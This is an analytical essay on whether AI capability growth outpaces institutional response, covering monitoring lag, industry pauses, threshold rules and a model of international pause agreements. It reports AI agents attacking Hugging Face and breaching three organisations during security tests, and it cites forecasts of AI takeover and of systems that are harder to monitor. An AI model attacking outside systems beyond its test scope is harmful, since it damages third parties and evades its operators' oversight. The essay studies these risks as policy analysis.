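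*OpenAI同日发布两份文件* (吕, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that nobody can assume alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, will keep pace with abilities, and that more capable systems may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on the same day that no laboratory had made alignment and monitoring reliable enough to continue at full speed for much longer. One of his reasons, according to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026), is that developers grow large models through repeated optimisation, so they can understand individual parts without being able to explain how the whole works.

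Faster progress also widens the gap between unreleased models and those the public can examine, even if companies don't hold models back for longer. A model three months ahead has a time horizon 1.3 times as long if horizons double every seven months, and 1.8 times as long if they double every 3.6 months. Outsiders can't easily find out how large the lead is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

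Finally, some mistakes can't be undone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They expected this to force societies to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, for example about new weapons, while human deliberation would not speed up to match. Six and a half years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test, but at ten times the speed, governments would have had about eight months.

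Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave three days of lectures on the situation in November 2026. In a related podcast, summarised by thezvi, he predicted very rapid progress soon and said AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Some people at AI companies share these concerns. OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Concern from experts inside the companies is a good reason to investigate the question, but it doesn't show that an explosion is likely. The evidence for saturated tests and shorter checking times is much better than the evidence for an irreversible disaster, which has not yet happened.

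### How long people took to notice the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and two outside groups published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

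Other cases took longer to come to light. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

OpenAI traced the attack to its agents in less than a tenth of the 3.6-month doubling time, while Anthropic took about one doubling time to disclose the earliest of its incidents. Most laws take far longer to pass. But companies can disclose only the incidents they discover, so these cases probably understate how long detection takes in general.

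Measuring the response time in doublings also makes OpenAI's response look better than it was. The company learned that its own agents were involved a week after the attack had ended. An operator has to respond to a fast attack before it ends, and slower progress in abilities would not help an operator who isn't monitoring its agents.

### The calls for a slower pace, and the pauses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was beginning to drive its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because the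 models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but he now thought researchers could use an extra year or two to make a serious failure much less likely.

Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, setting common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not ask companies to stop training models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit such evaluators too. Pachocki had already written that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports.

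Some companies did slow down. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident while it improved security and monitoring. OpenAI said in August that the pause had lasted two weeks. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. It also began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

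These pauses show that the rate of progress is partly a choice, which is a serious objection to treating the trend as a law of nature. But they were short: at 3.6 months per doubling, six weeks is about 0.4 of a doubling. If progress then resumes at the old rate, every later point on the chart is delayed by six weeks and the slope stays the same.

A waiting period between models could slow the growth in agents' abilities. Anthropic is testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next generation. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new generation every four months and made no progress during the wait, a doubling time of 3.6 months would rise to about four months with a 14-day wait, and to between 5.4 and 6.3 months with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers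 could keep working with the previous model.

Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow down and companies could instead hold back the release of new abilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect the public from misuse of the newest models. But it would also widen the gap between what companies have and what the public knows, and do nothing about accidents during testing.

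Others think Amodei's plan is far too weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On the day the essay came out, US Representative Greg Casar promoted a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Amodei's hope that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, because to stay in the lead Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

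### Why others rejected a slowdown

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says AI companies don't have to choose between speed and safety. According to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, he thinks market forces already keep these companies in check, so new laws are not really necessary. He says a company should stop if its product, or the company itself, seems out of control. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that customers will choose the agents they can trust and that companies face large liabilities if their models cause harm. He adds that Meta delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns without any agreement with its rivals.

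This argument is strong for faults that customers notice, because a company whose agent deletes its customers' files will lose business until it fixes the problem. It is much weaker for harm to people who never chose the product, or for harm during tests before there is a product. Liability also can't make a company pay more than it owns, so it gives too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Huang's rule works only if a company notices in time that it is losing control, and OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face to recognise the agents as its own.

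Huang also told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). Slow adoption and the short time remaining suggest the risk is low, but no existing evidence could show that it is zero.

Trump called the fear that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and said the campaign for a slowdown played into the hands of his opponents and China, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). His main practical argument, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*, is that slowing down would give China the advantage. China's *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the same proposal as an American attempt to hold China back. They can't both be right about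 who would gain, but if each side believes the other would, neither will slow down without a way to check on its rival.

Competition between companies creates a similar problem. The investor Gene Munster, quoted by Asianet Newsable, argued that companies would not slow down measurably because each would fear losing to the others. He compared the likely effect to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200. Pauses so far have slowed companies somewhat more than that, but no company has given up its position for long. A law binding every company would remove much of this fear within one country.

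Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block supports independent evaluations but objects to limits that the leading AI companies negotiate among themselves, because those companies could use the limits to protect their lead. His objection is a good reason for a public authority to set them. Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks warned that coordination could fragment the rules, raise costs and give open-source AI an advantage. Anthropic may benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals, and Nvidia benefits from selling more chips, so commercial motives give little reason to believe one side over the other.

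### Faster defences and administration

AI can also help people respond faster. OpenAI says it is developing automated researchers partly because they could work on alignment, protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. George Kurtz of the security company CrowdStrike points out that available models can already do dangerous things, so defenders need better tools even if development slows.

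How much this helps depends on which part of the response gets faster. If AI made noticing the problem and carrying out the law ten times as fast in the two-year example, the total would fall only from 24 months to 18.6, because legislators would still need 18 months to agree. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would grow 36-fold during that time instead of a hundredfold. If AI also halved the time needed for agreement, horizons would grow only about sixfold.

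AI could probably speed up much of the government's administrative work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* lists analysing information, investigating possible offences and coordinating government bodies as examples. But it warns that soldiers and civil servants limit a president's power partly because they have their own values and interests, which AI systems that replaced them might lack.

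Companies are also putting more people on safety. OpenAI's recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, a rate that would double it about every ten months. AI help may make each hour more productive, but the figure measures only effort, so it can't show whether safety kept pace with abilities. For that, OpenAI would need to measure results, such as the share of its agents' harmful actions that its monitoring catches.

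### Rules that wait for a threshold

A legislature can respond faster by agreeing on a rule before it is needed. In the two-year example, the 18 months of negotiation would be unnecessary if a law were already in place that took effect when a model passed a stated level of ability. Noticing and acting would still take six months, during which horizons would grow about threefold at the faster pace.

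Under Amodei's proposal, authorities could block the training or use of a model that reached a given level of ability without meeting the matching safety standards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines pacing as controlling when AI above a stated level is developed within a country. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies write speed limits into their policies and ask an outside body to approve any decision to improve AI rapidly.

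Rules that take effect when a model crosses a threshold don't depend on predicted dates, so they work whether progress is slow or fast. But someone has to be able to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatically faster research, yet in November 2026 informed people still disagreed about whether the company had met it. If a test saturates just below the threshold, the rule may never take effect.

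The AI Act uses a threshold that is easier to measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model just above the threshold today could be matched two years from now with a ninth of the computing, and the new model would fall well below the threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law, which should help if it does so often enough.

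### Whether contested forecasts justify acting now

Much of the alarm in November 2026 came from forecasts that had just changed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI system able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report on Anthropic. Since one report accounted for most of that change, another could reverse it. thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome, but that giving it no serious chance is clearly a mistake.

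Concern about slow institutions does not depend on these forecasts. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, agents' time horizons grow elevenfold while institutions take two years to respond. The forecasts matter more for choosing a remedy. Governments may have time to build better testing and quicker procedures if progress stays near the old pace, but if abilities are about to grow much faster, only a slowdown would give them that time.

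A slowdown could also do harm by delaying medical cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. Whether a slowdown is worth this harm depends on how much risk the extra time would remove, which nobody has measured. thezvi advises making plans that would work whether or not AI becomes superhuman in 2027.

### How long an agreement between rivals could last

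A country that slows down alone may fall behind, as Trump fears. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asked how long a leading country could safely wait and when two rivals could keep an agreement to pause. His model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

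If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less and less to copy. Gan took the 12 months from a judgment by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so this isn't independent evidence that a real leader would have a year. But if that judgment is roughly right, the leader would not lose its lead by delaying six weeks.

If both countries pause AI research, the gap between their AI abilities stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that secretly resumes research later in the pause therefore catches up faster, leaving the leader less time to detect the breach and respond. The more often inspectors need to check for breaches, the more the inspections cost.

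| Months into the pause | Time for a secret programme to catch up | Average time to discover a breach that would still deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

The discovery times are longer than the catch-up times because inspectors don't have to catch every breach to deter cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breach 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A breach that the other side discovers in time leads to a race. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average, which is no more than 2.5 once p reaches about 32%. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

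Inspections must also cost the countries less than they gain from cooperating. Inspections strict enough to deter cheating stop meeting this condition 18.9 months into the pause, when a secret programme would need 6.9 months to catch up. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but paying for it would leave them worse off than racing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a five-year pause, more than three times as long.

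The date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
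| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Gan calls his example illustrative and says he has no evidence to guide some of the values he gives to survival and control. His model includes the cost of inspections but not the risk of revealing military secrets to a rival. It also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage just by overtaking the leader during the pause. Yet in his simulation, the leader would still be the first to develop AI that is better than the top human experts, because it resumes research when the pause ends. Even with an agreement that makes cooperation possible, both countries might still choose to race.

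Gan's model also suggests that waiting periods such as the one Amodei proposes could make the world less safe even if they make one country's AI safer. Gan simulated a rule that required the leading country's researchers to use an older AI model while the follower faced no limits. The rule lowered the risk from the leader's own programme but raised the world's risk of catastrophe from 80% to 87%, because it slowed the leader late in development and let the follower catch up when AI was most dangerous. These percentages depend on the risks Gan assumed.

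An agreement to pause becomes harder to keep over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. If the countries also agreed to stop adding chips, and could verify it, a secret programme started in the second year would take as long to catch up as one started on the first day. Inspectors would then have to count chips as well as monitor how people use them.
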